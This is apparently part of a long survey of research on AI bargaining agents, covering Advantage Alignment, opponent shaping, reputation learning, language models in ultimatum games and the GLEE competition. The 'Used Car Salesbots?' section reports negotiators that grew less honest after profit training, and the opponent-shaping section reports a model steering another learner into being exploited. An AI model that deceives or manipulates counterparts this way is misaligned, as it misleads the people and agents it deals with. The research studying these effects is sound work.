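Piche and colleagues tested the finished agents against copies of themselves, cooperative agents and greedy ones. In Split No-Comm, they could program the cooperative and greedy agents directly. In Trust-and-Split, they had to train these opponents, the cooperative ones on the two agents' combined reward and the greedy ones on their own reward. The table gives average points per round.

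| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment v. cooperative | 134 v. 102.7 | 44.9 v. 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment v. greedy | 82.0 v. 86.5 | 26.2 v. 30.0 |
| Cooperative v. greedy | 68.3 v. 141.7 | 17.5 v. 50.6 |
| Greedy with itself | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

Against an Advantage Alignment agent in Trust-and-Split, a counterpart earned 37.1 points by always cooperating and 30.0 by being greedy. In Split No-Comm, it earned 102.7 by always cooperating and 86.5 by being greedy. Greed earned less than cooperation in both games, as deterrence requires. Against the cooperative agents in Trust-and-Split, a greedy counterpart earned 50.6.

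The trained agents are not entirely fair. In Split No-Comm, they scored 134 points against the programmed cooperator, which scored 102.7, so an agent that never retaliates still gets less than its fair share.

Piche and colleagues then fixed an Advantage Alignment agent's policy and trained a new agent against it with ordinary reinforcement learning. The new agent learned to cooperate, although the same kind of training had produced an agent that exploited GPT-OSS-120B. What an agent trained this way learns therefore depends heavily on whether its counterpart retaliates. This is probably the paper's most useful result for a company whose agent will meet unknown learners, because the company doesn't have to control how those learners are trained.

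The method isn't reliable yet. Two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5 points per round, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. All three attempts to train a different model, Olmo 3 7B, with the same settings failed when its output became malformed after about 400 steps. In Split No-Comm, self-play also failed when the agent played only against its latest version. In the successful runs, it played half its games against stored earlier versions.

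The evaluation always paired agents from the same training run, so it shows that an agent can cooperate with a copy of itself, but not that agents trained separately by two companies would cooperate with each other. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in either bargaining game.

### Shaping can also exploit

An agent that can influence what its counterpart learns doesn't necessarily make the counterpart fairer. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one small language model to shape how another learned. The pair played five consecutive games of 20 rounds each. The target model learned in the ordinary way after each game, while the shaper updated only after all five, to maximize its total reward. The shaper also received a running count of past outcomes, so it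 could track how the target's behaviour was changing.

In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting, for 1 point each. The shaper averaged 3.96 points per round and its target only 0.10, so the target had learned to keep cooperating with an agent that almost always defected. The target could have earned more by always defecting. During training, the shaper first cooperated enough to keep the target cooperating, then slowly reduced its own cooperation.

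In the game of chicken, the shaper stopped swerving early in training and the target learned to swerve. The shaper averaged 2.98 points and the target 1.01, whereas each would have got 2 if both had swerved. A proposer could presumably shape a responder in the same way, by insisting on most of the money until the responder gets used to taking the rest.

The same method also produced cooperation when the shaper benefited from it. In the stag hunt, two hunters each get 4 points if both go for the stag, but a hunter who goes for it alone risks getting nothing. Ordinary learners averaged 1.30, while the shaper and its target both averaged 3.96. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to 6 points, both agents learned to cooperate, and the target's average rose from 1 to 2.86.

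Giving an ordinary learner a fuller record of the current game didn't have these effects in the prisoner's dilemma, so the shaper's advantage there came from training across the target's updates. The experiments used a single two-billion-parameter model that could choose only between two one-word moves. They still suggest a dilemma for anyone who deploys a bargaining agent. A counterpart may be able to shape an agent that keeps learning from its negotiations, or practise against one with a fixed policy, as the small Qwen model did against GPT-OSS-120B.

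### Learning to manage a reputation

Advantage Alignment agents respond to what the same counterpart did earlier. An agent that meets many counterparts also has to learn how its treatment of one affects what others do. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a donation game. A donor looks at the recipient's record and chooses how much to give. The donor loses less from the gift than the recipient gains. The recipient then adds a rating to the donor's record, which later donors will see.

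When an ordinary learner gives money, it bears the cost immediately. The benefit comes later and through other agents, so the learner can easily miss it. Lin and colleagues have the learner build its own model of each counterpart from public behaviour, then calculate the whole chain of effects that follows from a gift. Suppose giving $1 more would improve the learner's rating enough for four later donors to give it 40 cents more each. The extra $1 would return $1.60, so the learner would increase its gift.

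In the main test, the learner had to work out both whom to give to and how to rate others. Some of the agents around it cooperated according to reputation, and others never gave anything. The learner earned 99 percent of what it could have earned under full cooperation. Four other learning methods ended up treating everyone the same. Lin and colleagues show the behaviour of two of these in detail, and both gave almost nothing to anybody. When no pair met more than once, the new method's result fell to 79 percent. It still chose whom to give to, but rated everyone the same.

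The learner doesn't need to know the other agents' rewards or see inside their policies, so the method suits dealings with other companies' agents better than Advantage Alignment's training does. But the learner needs public ratings and enough observations to model the agents that give them. The other agents in these tests followed fixed rules, so the results don't show what would happen if all the agents tried to manage their reputations at once.

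### What training for profit does to a negotiator

A company that trains a negotiating agent might simply reward it for the money it makes. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way. In each round, a buyer and a seller each send a message and name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. If they haven't agreed when the rounds run out, both get nothing. The ten items in the main tests were groceries and household goods such as rice and soap.

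At first, only one side was trained. When the trained side knew both price limits and the other side didn't, a trained buyer lowered the price by about 45 percent of the gain from the trade. A trained seller raised it by 35 or 47 percent of the gain, depending on the learning algorithm. On a used car with a $3,000 gain to divide, 45 percent would change the price by $1,350.

The more aggressive seller pushed the average price slightly above the most the buyer should have been willing to pay, so the buyer lost money on average. Its deal rate was 28 percentage points lower than the untrained seller's, while the other trained seller's was 13 points lower. As a result, it achieved only 18 percent of the available gain from training, compared with 31 percent for the other trained seller, despite getting better prices. When neither side knew the other's limit, both trained sellers earned less than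 the untrained one, apparently because they lost too many deals.

Training also made the agents less honest, although nobody had rewarded them for lying. Another language model, GPT-5.2, rated them on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest). In the same setting, the trained buyers' ratings fell by about 0.35 points, and the trained sellers' by 0.44 and 0.72. Some ratings of the untrained counterparts also fell, but by less, so training may not account for the whole drop.

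Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a single model to play both roles against itself. Prices mostly moved in the seller's favour rather than toward an even split, and the agents closed fewer deals. When only the buyer knew both limits, one version realized 83 percent of the available gains, down from 90 percent before training. The messages stayed polite and bland even as the prices became extreme. In one negotiation over salt, the buyer's limit was $6.17 and the seller's was $4.52. The untrained model settled at $5.84, but the trained one agreed on $6.50, above the buyer's limit.

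These agents remember nothing from one negotiation to the next, so a counterpart can't get better treatment later by walking away. The untrained counterparts also accepted prices at which they lost money. Training against a firmer counterpart might have produced a less greedy agent, as it did in Trust-and-Split, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues didn't test this.

### How close this comes to an acceptance curve

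The acceptance formula is a rule for costly refusals, and most of these games never require one.

| Game | Can a refusal stop the deal? | What retaliation costs at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game with $5 and $2 offers | Yes, the responder accepts or refuses | $2 |
| Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split | No, a rule divides the items in proportion to the requests | Nothing, and it usually gains points |
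| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | No, there is no offer | Nothing, it gains a point |
| Donation game | No, the donor decides alone | Nothing, the donor saves the gift |
| *Used Car Salesbots?* | Yes, the prices may never meet | The gain from the trade |

In Trust-and-Split, an agent facing a greedy counterpart does best at that moment by asking for all the coins itself. Advantage Alignment adds the restraint to cooperate with agents that cooperate. An ultimatum responder needs nearly the opposite skill, because it has to learn to refuse low offers.

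The update could in principle produce costly refusals. Suppose a responder currently accepts half of all $2 offers. Refusing one leaves it $1 below its average and the proposer $4 below its own. With the same history of bad rounds as in the earlier example, the update would score the refusal at −1 + (−4) × (−2.27) = +8.1 and make it more likely. Piche and colleagues didn't train agents on a game of this kind. The extra term doesn't include a fixed standard of fairness. It takes effect when an agent does worse than in comparable games, so a responder that gets the same low offers in every game might learn nothing from them.

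The agents learned to retaliate much more often than deterrence requires. In Trust-and-Split, a greedy agent gains 5 points by asking for all the coins with a losing hand. If its counterpart retaliates in the next round, the greedy agent loses 50 points when it has the winning hand and nothing otherwise, or 25 on average. Retaliating slightly more than 20 percent of the time would therefore make greed unprofitable. The threshold rises to 40 percent if the greedy agent can get all ten coins by lying about its hand. The greedy agents earned 30.0 points per round, which is what they would earn against an agent that cooperates in the first round and retaliates in the other nine.

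Harsh retaliation is easier for a learner to detect, but Piche and colleagues tested it mainly against agents that were fully cooperative, fully greedy, or able to learn either behavior. They don't report how the agents respond to a counterpart that consistently asks for slightly too much. A graded acceptance curve would differ most from tit-for-tat in that case. Small disagreements also reduce payoffs very little under their division rule. If both agents ask for six of ten equally valued items, each gets five.

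The small ultimatum game from 2020 is still the closest match to a learned acceptance curve. It has only one unfair offer, so a responder can learn only one point on the curve.

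## How language models respond to low offers in controlled tests

A company can make a bargaining agent by giving a general language model written instructions instead of training its own. Researchers have had such models play the ultimatum game, much as they do with people, and the same product test applies.

### An €8 offer out of €40

In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) collected more than 400,000 decisions from 17 models that anyone can download and run. A proposer could split €40 equally or keep €32 and offer €8. Every responder faced the €8 offer.

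Most prompts gave the model a personality from a five-point scale based on the "Dark Factor", a psychological measure of how readily a person pursues their own gain at other people's expense. The level 1 prompt described the agent as putting fairness and cooperation before personal gain, and the level 5 prompt described it as ruthlessly pursuing its own interests. A baseline prompt included no personality.

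Proposers followed these descriptions closely. The share of fair offers fell from 91 percent at level 1 to 42 percent at level 3 and 17 percent at level 5. Responders changed less and in no steady direction, accepting the €8 offer 69 percent of the time at level 1, 92 percent at level 3 and 75 percent at level 5.

An accepted fair offer earns the proposer €20, and an accepted €8 offer earns €32. The €8 offer therefore earns more on average than an accepted fair offer if responders accept it more than 62.5 percent (20/32) of the time.

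| Responders | Accept €8 | Proposer expects from offering €8 | Best offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least selfish prompt (level 1) | 68.9% | €22.05 | €8 |
| Middle prompt (level 3) | 91.6% | €29.31 | €8 |
| Most selfish prompt (level 5) | 75.4% | €24.13 | €8 |
| All prompts together | 80.4% | €25.73 | €8 |
| Firmest single model, all prompts | 19.6% | €6.27 | €20 |

(The last column assumes that responders always accept an equal split. With only two offers to choose from, it can't show whether €4 or €12 would have earned even more.)

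As a group, these models accept low offers too often to deter them. Five of the 17 accepted every €8 offer whatever their personality, and the other 12 accepted about 72 percent on average. An uncensored version of Llama 2, an old Meta model, accepted the fewest. Many of the models accepted nearly everything or refused nearly everything, so a proposer that could find out which model it was facing would know most of what it needed to choose an offer.

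Proposers had no information about the responder at any level. Only the description of their own personality changed between levels, so deterrence does not explain the fair offers at level 1. A level 1 proposer facing level 1 responders gave up about €2 per deal on average by being fair.

Ferraz and colleagues compare the models with 4,166 people from an earlier study and report that the human responders accepted 81 percent of the €8 offers, almost the same as the models' rate. The human figure may be wrong, because it is three times the rate at which the Californian students accepted the same share. The paper also says in some places that selfish people accept unfair offers more often than others do, and in other places that they refuse more often. Both problems would be explained if the human figures had counted refusals as acceptances, which would make the actual human acceptance rate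 19 percent. That is only a guess, but it makes the close match between models and people weak evidence for any conclusion.

### Asking models for their minimum

Araujo and Uhlig asked each responder model for the lowest share it would accept, rather than showing it an offer. They tested six models: a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, a small and a large Llama, and Mistral 7B. The pot was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The prompts also varied whether the model acted for itself or for a person, and whether the other side was a person or another AI. The researchers ran each combination 50 times.

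The results fall into three patterns. In "Spock mode", a model keeps almost everything as proposer and accepts almost anything as responder. In "human mode", it makes roughly equal offers and rejects low ones. In "altruistic mode", it gives away well over half the pot. The same model can switch from one pattern to another when the prompt changes.

The case closest to two bargaining agents is an AI playing for itself against another AI. With a $10 pot, Araujo and Uhlig's regressions imply these averages:

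| Model | Offers as proposer | Demands as responder |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 32B | $5.40 | $1.93 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $5.00 | $1.90 |
| GPT-5 mini | $0.88 | $0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | $6.80 | $2.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $9.17 | $0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | $5.70 | $4.57 |

If a responder has a fixed minimum, the proposer's best offer is that minimum, so a lowball offer is the best choice against five of the six models. A proposer that knew the large Llama's minimum could offer it 24 cents and keep $9.76, although the same model would have given away $9.17 as proposer. Mistral's minimum is usually half, but it varies a lot, so Mistral would often reject an offer at its average minimum. The best offer to Mistral is probably close to $5.

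The size of the pot affected the percentage that most of the models demanded, though in theory it shouldn't. When playing for itself against another AI, the large Llama demanded about 2 percent of $10 and, according to the regression, about half of $10,000. The small Llama's demand fell toward zero as the pot grew, and GPT-5 mini's stayed below 1 percent throughout.

Some models were also inconsistent between the two roles. DeepSeek advised people to offer an AI responder about 10 percent, which it would have refused in that role. As the AI responder to a person, it demanded between 13 and 27 percent, depending on the pot.

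Proposers offered more than they needed to, partly to avoid refusals. Many of the models' written explanations describe refusal as the main risk and a generous offer as a way to reduce it. In one, Mistral suggested keeping $1 and giving the other side $9. This generosity protects responders that would accept low offers, but only while proposers don't know their minimum. That protection also depends on which model is proposing, since GPT-5 mini offered other AIs less than a dollar.

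Araujo and Uhlig estimate that the large Llama gave up about 96 percent of what it could have earned from another AI. GPT-5 mini gave up about 8 percent against other AIs but 60 percent against people. The figure for people is higher because Araujo and Uhlig assume people refuse anything under a quarter of the pot. They suspect the generosity comes from training models to be helpful and polite, but they didn't test this.

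The models only stated these minimums and never had to turn down an actual offer, so their answers don't show whether a model that asks for at least $2.29 would refuse $2. The answers also describe a fixed threshold and don't show whether a model can refuse with a chosen probability.

### Tests in which a refusal isn't final

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) had six models bargain over $10 in 2,700 games, with each agent told to be greedy, fair or selfless. If the responder refused an offer, the game went to another round, up to five in total. The reported acceptance rates count games that ended in a deal, not individual offers that were accepted. The product test therefore doesn't apply, because a responder could turn down $2, take $4 in the next round and still count as having accepted.

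Two fair agents always made a deal, nearly always on the first offer. Two greedy agents reached a deal in about 94 percent of games. Yadav and colleagues had set the standard in advance that a greedy proposer should ask for at least 70 percent of the pot and a greedy responder should hold out for at least 60 percent. Those shares add up to more than the whole pot, so at least one agent must have settled for less in each deal.

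The agents also had to pick a strategy from a list, and they almost always picked one that suited their assigned character. (This finding comes from an October 2026 correction, because the original analysis included combinations of character and strategy that never occurred.) But agents assigned a greedy character did not get correspondingly greedy results. Telling an agent to be tough therefore does not commit it to refusing low offers. A rule specifying which offers it must refuse would be easier to check.

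*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with language models and purpose-built Bayesian agents. Three players each started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and $1. Players took turns proposing a swap, such as four red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined. If both accepted, the game picked one of them at random to make the trade. After nine proposals, each person received the increase in their chips' value.

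The Bayesian agents keep a list of the values the other players might have, with a probability for each. They propose the swap with the highest expected gain, and after every answer they cross out the values that don't fit it. The language models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both in versions from May 2024. Every group contained only one kind of player. These are the averages for the game with three colours:

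| Group | Share of possible gains achieved | Proposer's gain per accepted swap | Chips given per chip received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o and the human players achieved almost the same total. People mostly proposed even swaps, whereas the language models gave away more chips than they received, and the other models usually accepted these trades.

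In the experiment by Qian and colleagues, the models were mostly responding to generous offers from other models, so the results don't show that language models accept low offers more readily than people do. The researchers compare the gains from accepted and refused swaps, not acceptance rates for offers of different sizes, so we can't calculate a proposer's best offer from their results. They do warn that more aggressive counterparts could exploit models that concede this much.

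The Bayesian agents would be easy to exploit too. They are designed to accept any swap that leaves them better off, and they did well because everyone in their group played the same way. As proposers, they also assume that other players refuse only unprofitable swaps. If a responder values its blue chips at 30 cents each, it might still refuse to trade one for a 50-cent green chip, holding out for a larger share of the gain. The Bayesian agent would then infer that the responder values blue chips at 50 cents or more, and would have to offer more next time. Patient buyers exploit the same weakness in price-setting algorithms.

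### Ten rounds with the same partner

One simulation contradicts the idea that a proposer might learn to raise low offers if a language model refuses them often enough in repeated play. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) describes Light Society, a system in which language models play people with profiles from the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey. In one check of the system's realism, 300 pairs played the ultimatum game for ten rounds over a pot of 100.

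In a single-round version, the average offer was 41.0, about what people offer. In the repeated version, the average offer fell from 40.0 in the first round to 26.9 in the tenth. The refusal rate rose through the middle rounds to a peak of 19 percent in round seven, then fell to about 2 percent.

Responders refused too rarely to make low offers unprofitable on average. A proposer that offers 26.9 keeps 73.1 if the responder accepts, so it earns less than it would from an accepted equal split only if responders refuse more than 32 percent of the time. Responders would have had to refuse about 18 percent of the time to make 26.9 less profitable than the opening offer of 40, but they reached even that rate only around the peak. The average proposer earned nearly 72 in the last round, up from at most 60 in the first.

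(Averages can mislead here, because responders refused very low offers far more often than moderate ones. Proposers who offered almost nothing may well have lost money by it.)

Timing probably also mattered. Responders refused most in round seven and then largely stopped, although offers had not improved. If a proposer keeps its offer low after a refusal and the responder accepts in the next round, the proposer learns that it doesn't need to offer more. If the agents knew that the tenth round was the last, responders also had less and less to gain from a reputation for refusing low offers. But a known ending can't explain the whole pattern, because proposers in the reputation model with stubborn types make fair offers early and low ones only near the end, whereas the proposers in this test lowered their offers as refusals rose.

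Alternatively, each proposer may have been searching for the lowest offer its partner would accept. Refusals would then peak while proposers were testing low offers and fade once they had found one their partners accepted. Some firm responders may still have been getting 40 in the last round while soft ones got 15, in which case refusing would have won the firm ones better offers. The round-by-round averages can't distinguish between the two explanations, but the history of each pair could.

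Guan and colleagues think the pattern resembles how people behave in repeated experiments, and they advise treating the system's results as hypotheses to test on people. They didn't include a comparison group whose responders kept refusing, so the study doesn't show whether that would have stopped the decline.

### Fear, anger and the proposer's gamble

Refusals deter a cautious proposer more easily than a risk-seeking one, so anything that changes the proposer's risk tolerance could change how often a responder has to refuse.

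In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) studied how induced emotions affect language models' choices. Much of the work used Qwen3-4B, a small model that can reason in writing before it answers. They asked it to choose between a sure amount and a lottery with a stated chance of winning, and varied the amounts and the odds.

Without any induced emotion, the reasoning model followed expected value very closely. It took the sure amount when the lottery was worth less on average and switched abruptly to the lottery once it was worth more. Yudkowsky's formula needs a proposer like this because the formula's margin is so thin. Models that answered without reasoning first were less consistent and often violated basic rules of rational choice.

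Emotional prompts overrode the model's comparison of the lottery with the sure amount. A prompt that induced even mild fear stopped the model from gambling at all, while anger made it gamble more, even when the lottery was worth less. If this carries over to bargaining, a frightened proposer would make fair offers even to a responder that accepts everything, and an angry one would make lowball offers even to a responder that refuses them often enough to make them unprofitable.

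Tak and colleagues also induced emotions by adding a pattern associated with each emotion to the model's internal activations. Compared with prompting, this produced shifts that were more gradual and closer to human ones, but less reliable. The effect of prompts matters more for negotiation, because a counterpart can send text but normally can't change the activations. An angry message from the other side may not have the same effect as an instruction to be angry.

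When offered a choice between a known 50 percent chance of winning and an unknown chance with the same expected value, the model strongly preferred the known one. A proposer with this preference might avoid lowballing a responder whose policy it can't see, simply because it doesn't know the odds of acceptance. However, the test used lotteries, and the model may treat another agent's decision differently.

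### Why these acceptance rates may not carry over

The ultimatum game is one of the most written-about games in economics, so language models have seen its standard solution and experimental results in their training data. Based on the models' written explanations, Araujo and Uhlig doubt that the models merely copied published findings, but they caution that such explanations don't reliably show how a model arrived at its offer. In some explanations, the models misused game theory terms, for instance by recommending tit-for-tat in a one-round game. A less familiar game, like the one with the chips, partly avoids the risk of copying.

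Small changes in the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. The large Llama offered an AI responder about 92 percent of a $10 pot when it played for itself and about 20 percent when it advised a person. An acceptance rate measured with one prompt may be a very poor guide to how an agent behaves when it runs on the same model with a company's own instructions.

The models had nothing to gain or lose. People's refusals changed when Oechssler and colleagues switched the prize from cash to lottery tickets, but for a language model, a $10,000 stake only puts a larger number in the prompt. A deployed agent differs in at least one way, because its refusals cost its owner money and the owner may respond by changing the agent's instructions.

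Most of the models are also small or date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates themselves will age quickly.

For calculated refusal, the biggest problem is that an acceptance rate between 0 and 100 percent doesn't mean the model chose that rate. A language model produces its answer by drawing at random from the words it considers likely. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In the simplest case, where the model answers with a single word, its probability of accepting is

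1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

where T is the temperature and g measures how strongly the model leans toward accepting. Suppose a model accepts $4 offers 83.2 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.8, exactly as the formula recommends. That requires g to be 1.28. If an engineer lowers the temperature to 0.2 to make the agent more predictable, the same model accepts 99.8 percent of the time, and $4 offers become very profitable. Nothing in the model's reasoning about fairness has changed.

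Ferraz and colleagues tested both temperatures and found that acceptance rates changed by only about five percentage points on average. A small change is expected from models that nearly always give the same answer, because they have little randomness to remove. The uncensored Llama 2's acceptance rate changed by 27 points, from about 6 percent at one temperature to about 33 percent at the other. An agent that is supposed to accept with a particular probability should therefore calculate that probability and use an outside random number generator, not rely on the randomness of its own answers.

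### How to test calculated refusal directly

None of these bargaining studies reports telling a responder to refuse with a set probability and telling the proposer that probability. The experiment would not be difficult, but it would need to test both agents, because the responder could fail to refuse at the set rate or the proposer could fail to adjust its offers to it.

The responder's half tests whether a model can follow the rule. Researchers would give it the formula and a random number generator, then show it offers of $4, $3, $2 and $1 in separate conversations, 1,000 times each. Its acceptance rates, each with a standard error of between one and two percentage points, should match the formula's. Researchers should also count how often the model accepts when the random draw calls for a refusal, because this measures commitment and a stated minimum does not.

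The proposer's half tests deterrence. The responder would be a simple program whose policy the researchers know exactly, and they would vary what they tell the proposer about that policy.

| What the proposer learns about the responder | Offer that earns it the most |
|---|---|
| It accepts every offer | $1 |
| It follows the formula with an exponent of 1.01 | $5, by about a cent or more |
| It follows the formula with an exponent of 1.5 | $5, by at least 44 cents |
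| It accepts at the rates of the high-scoring students | $4, by 57 cents |
| Its last 20 answers to $4 offers | Depends on the record |
| Nothing | Depends on what it assumes |

The row with the high-scoring students matters because so many models make equal offers anyway. A model that offers $5 in every row is fair or cautious, but refusals haven't deterred it. A model is responding to the acceptance curve if it offers $1 to the responder that accepts everything, $4 to the one that accepts like the students and $5 to the one that follows the formula. Comparing the two exponents would show how large the margin has to be before a model changes its offers.

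In some trials, the responder should follow the formula while the proposer gets no information about it. The responder then behaves the same way as in the informed trials, so any difference in first offers must come from the information. Other trials could give the proposer a true description of the formula that it cannot check, to test whether an unsupported claim deters low offers as well as readable code does.

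Showing the proposer a record of past answers would test a more realistic situation, in which it has to estimate the policy. Short records will often mislead it. A responder that uses an exponent of 1.5 accepts $4 offers 76 percent of the time, but about a quarter of its 20-answer records will contain at least 17 acceptances, which makes the offer look profitable. A proposer that calculates correctly will sometimes lowball this responder, and researchers shouldn't count that as a mistake.

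To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in fair offers from 50 to 60 percent, researchers would need about 390 proposers in each condition, fewer than half the number that Ferraz and colleagues ran for each prompt. They should repeat the test with several models on each side and in several wordings that don't resemble the ultimatum game, such as a dispute over how to share a refund. Paying the proposer's earnings to a real user would give that user, though not the model, a stake in the outcome. A final set of trials could run for many rounds with responders that always follow the formula, which is the comparison missing from Light Society.

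## Agent markets and competitions with unknown opponents

In a competition, an agent may meet hundreds of counterparts that other people have built, and it has to infer their policies from a few answers each. The GLEE Competition, which ran from August 1 to 29, 2026, put language models, rule-based programs and people into one pool to play three economic games. (GLEE stands for Games in Language-based Economic Environments.)

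### How GLEE scores a bargain

In GLEE's bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a pot, and each loses a set fraction of its payoff for every round that passes. The responder can accept, refuse and make the next proposal, or walk away, which leaves both with nothing. With a $10 pot and a 5 percent loss per round, a player that turns down $5 in the first round and gets $5 in the third has lost about 49 cents. Refusing therefore costs the responder much less than in the ultimatum game, and it costs the proposer less too. The two games are equivalent only in a known last round, when the proposer's offer is final.

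GLEE compares each payoff with what others earned in the same position and adjusts the result for the opponent's strength. With the percentile written as a fraction, a game's rating is

2000 + 8000 × (percentile − 0.5)

so a median payoff earns 2,000 points and the 60th percentile earns 2,800. The counterpart's payoff doesn't count, and neither does the total.

An agent has little chance to build a reputation in this pool. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) reports that players learned their opponent's identity in about half of games and typically met the same opponent only once or twice. Under the earlier rule for final offers, if proposers know an agent's identity in only half of its deals, reputation alone can't justify refusing an offer above $2.50 out of $10, even if they all keep perfect records.

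### Tougher opponents within 18 hours

Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, describe five agents they entered in the competition's last week. Milton was their main entry, and the other four mostly tested policy changes. Before each game's first move, the software used the game's identification number to assign it to the old or new policy, so both versions faced the same changing pool of opponents.

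Galat and Rizoiu's bargaining agents estimated how likely an opponent was to accept each offer, given the round, the cost of delay to both sides and, where known, the opponent's name. In these estimates, an opponent's answer to an offer lost half its weight every four hours, so an answer from 18 hours earlier had about 4 percent of the weight of a new one. Galat and Rizoiu chose this half-life because it best predicted later answers from earlier ones in a test with 16,984 observations. To pick an offer, an agent drew a plausible acceptance rate for each option from its estimates and chose the option that looked best under those rates, so it occasionally tried offers it knew little about.

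The short memory was useful because opponents' behaviour changed quickly. Over 18 hours, the same named opponents went from accepting 45 percent of the agents' near-equal offers to accepting 33 percent.

A proposer that relied on the previous day's acceptance rate would have been badly wrong. But the decline doesn't show that opponents were refusing offers to get better ones later, and Galat and Rizoiu don't identify a cause. GLEE allowed developers to change their agents' code during the competition. Scores were also relative, so once some agents got larger shares, others had to do the same to keep their ratings. The mix of games may also have changed, which could affect acceptance rates because patient players hold out for more than impatient ones.

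Deterrence also requires proposers to respond to refusals by offering more. One of the randomized trials comes close to showing this. It tested a new policy that estimated what the agent could expect after refusing an offer of a given size. Galat and Rizoiu had collected the policy's data while opponents were becoming tougher, so it underestimated the value of refusing, asked for too little and accepted offers too readily. In effect, other agents' refusals had trained it to concede. Galat and Rizoiu dropped the new policy after it scored 2.2 percentile points below the old one, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.3 points below to no difference.

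In another trial, Milton's demands were capped at the level of the three highest-ranked agents, about 57 percent of the pot in the first offer. Deals closed in 3.8 rounds instead of 4.5, but Milton's average share hardly changed.

Learning worked better in GLEE's negotiation game, where a buyer and a seller exchange price offers. Basing prices on learned acceptance rates raised the agents' results by 7.1 percentile points over a fixed schedule of concessions. The gain came mainly from games where both sides could see each other's valuations. When valuations were hidden, the learned prices did no better than the schedule, probably because a refusal could mean either that the opponent had a firm policy or that the price was unprofitable for it.

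Ratings were as unstable as acceptance rates. Milton was 11th of 460 agents in bargaining on August 28 and rose to 4th the next day. It then lost nearly 400 rating points within a day and finished 96th of 488. Its policy hadn't changed, and it still reached a deal in 99 percent of its games and averaged 49 percent of the pot. The other four agents' ratings moved with Milton's, so the change came from the rest of the pool.

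### Why an even split was often accepted but didn't pay

In *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, Srivastava and Aglan (2026) describe a rule-based agent that played 117,280 games without a language model. Their logs show that acceptance dropped sharply just below an even split. In one group of games where players had incomplete information and no known last round, opponents accepted 83 percent of opening offers of exactly half the pot, but only 61 percent of those that offered 48 percent.

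If those refusals had been final, offering 48 percent would have earned the proposer $3.16 on average from a $10 pot, compared with $4.14 for an even split. But bargaining continues after a refusal, so at these acceptance rates, offering 48 percent is better if the proposer expects to get more than about $4.45 after being refused. Milton's average of 49 percent suggests that many proposers could expect that much.

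Srivastava and Aglan tested this over 45 hours by having one copy of their agent open with an even split in every bargaining game where it moved first. That copy did worse than two unchanged copies by about 188 rating points per game, or a little over two percentile points. It also accepted some early offers that the others refused, which may explain part of the difference. They kept the even-split opening only for the kinds of game where it had done well. Opponents refused unfair offers often enough to deter a slightly unfair final offer, but their refusals didn't make fair openings generally profitable when the proposer could try again.

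The data provide little evidence against calculated refusal, although 93 percent of the 19,454 opponents that both refused and accepted offers in the same game fit a single fixed threshold. Srivastava and Aglan's agent normally raised its offer after a refusal, and an acceptance ended the game, so the accepted offer was usually the highest one. Even a responder that answered at random would therefore usually seem to have a threshold. Distinguishing a random responder from one with a threshold would require making the same offer to the same policy many times.

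Their fitted thresholds vary with patience. In one typical setting, the median threshold for an AI opponent was just over half the pot if it lost nothing by waiting, and 28 percent if it lost a fifth of its payoff each round. So a responder that refuses 40 percent of the pot may simply lose little by waiting.

The agent's minimum offer also depended on what it knew about its opponent. Drawing on ultimatum experiments with people, Srivastava and Aglan set this minimum at 37 percent of the pot for people, 26 percent for AI agents and 32 percent for opponents whose type was hidden. People's reputation for refusing low offers thus protected any player the agent recognized as human, while an AI agent had a higher minimum offer if the proposer didn't know its type.

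### The winner's changing policy

Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* that their agent finished first in the competition. A language model revised the agent's code between games, but ordinary code made almost all of its decisions during play. In 63 opening positions covered by one of its rules, the final bargaining version always asked for 55 percent of the pot. In 451 recorded positions that met the conditions of a separate rule for holding out, it refused 439 offers and accepted 12.

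Firmness evidently didn't prevent a high rating, but Fu and colleagues haven't isolated its effect because they made many other changes at the same time. They say that measuring the gains would require controlled comparisons.

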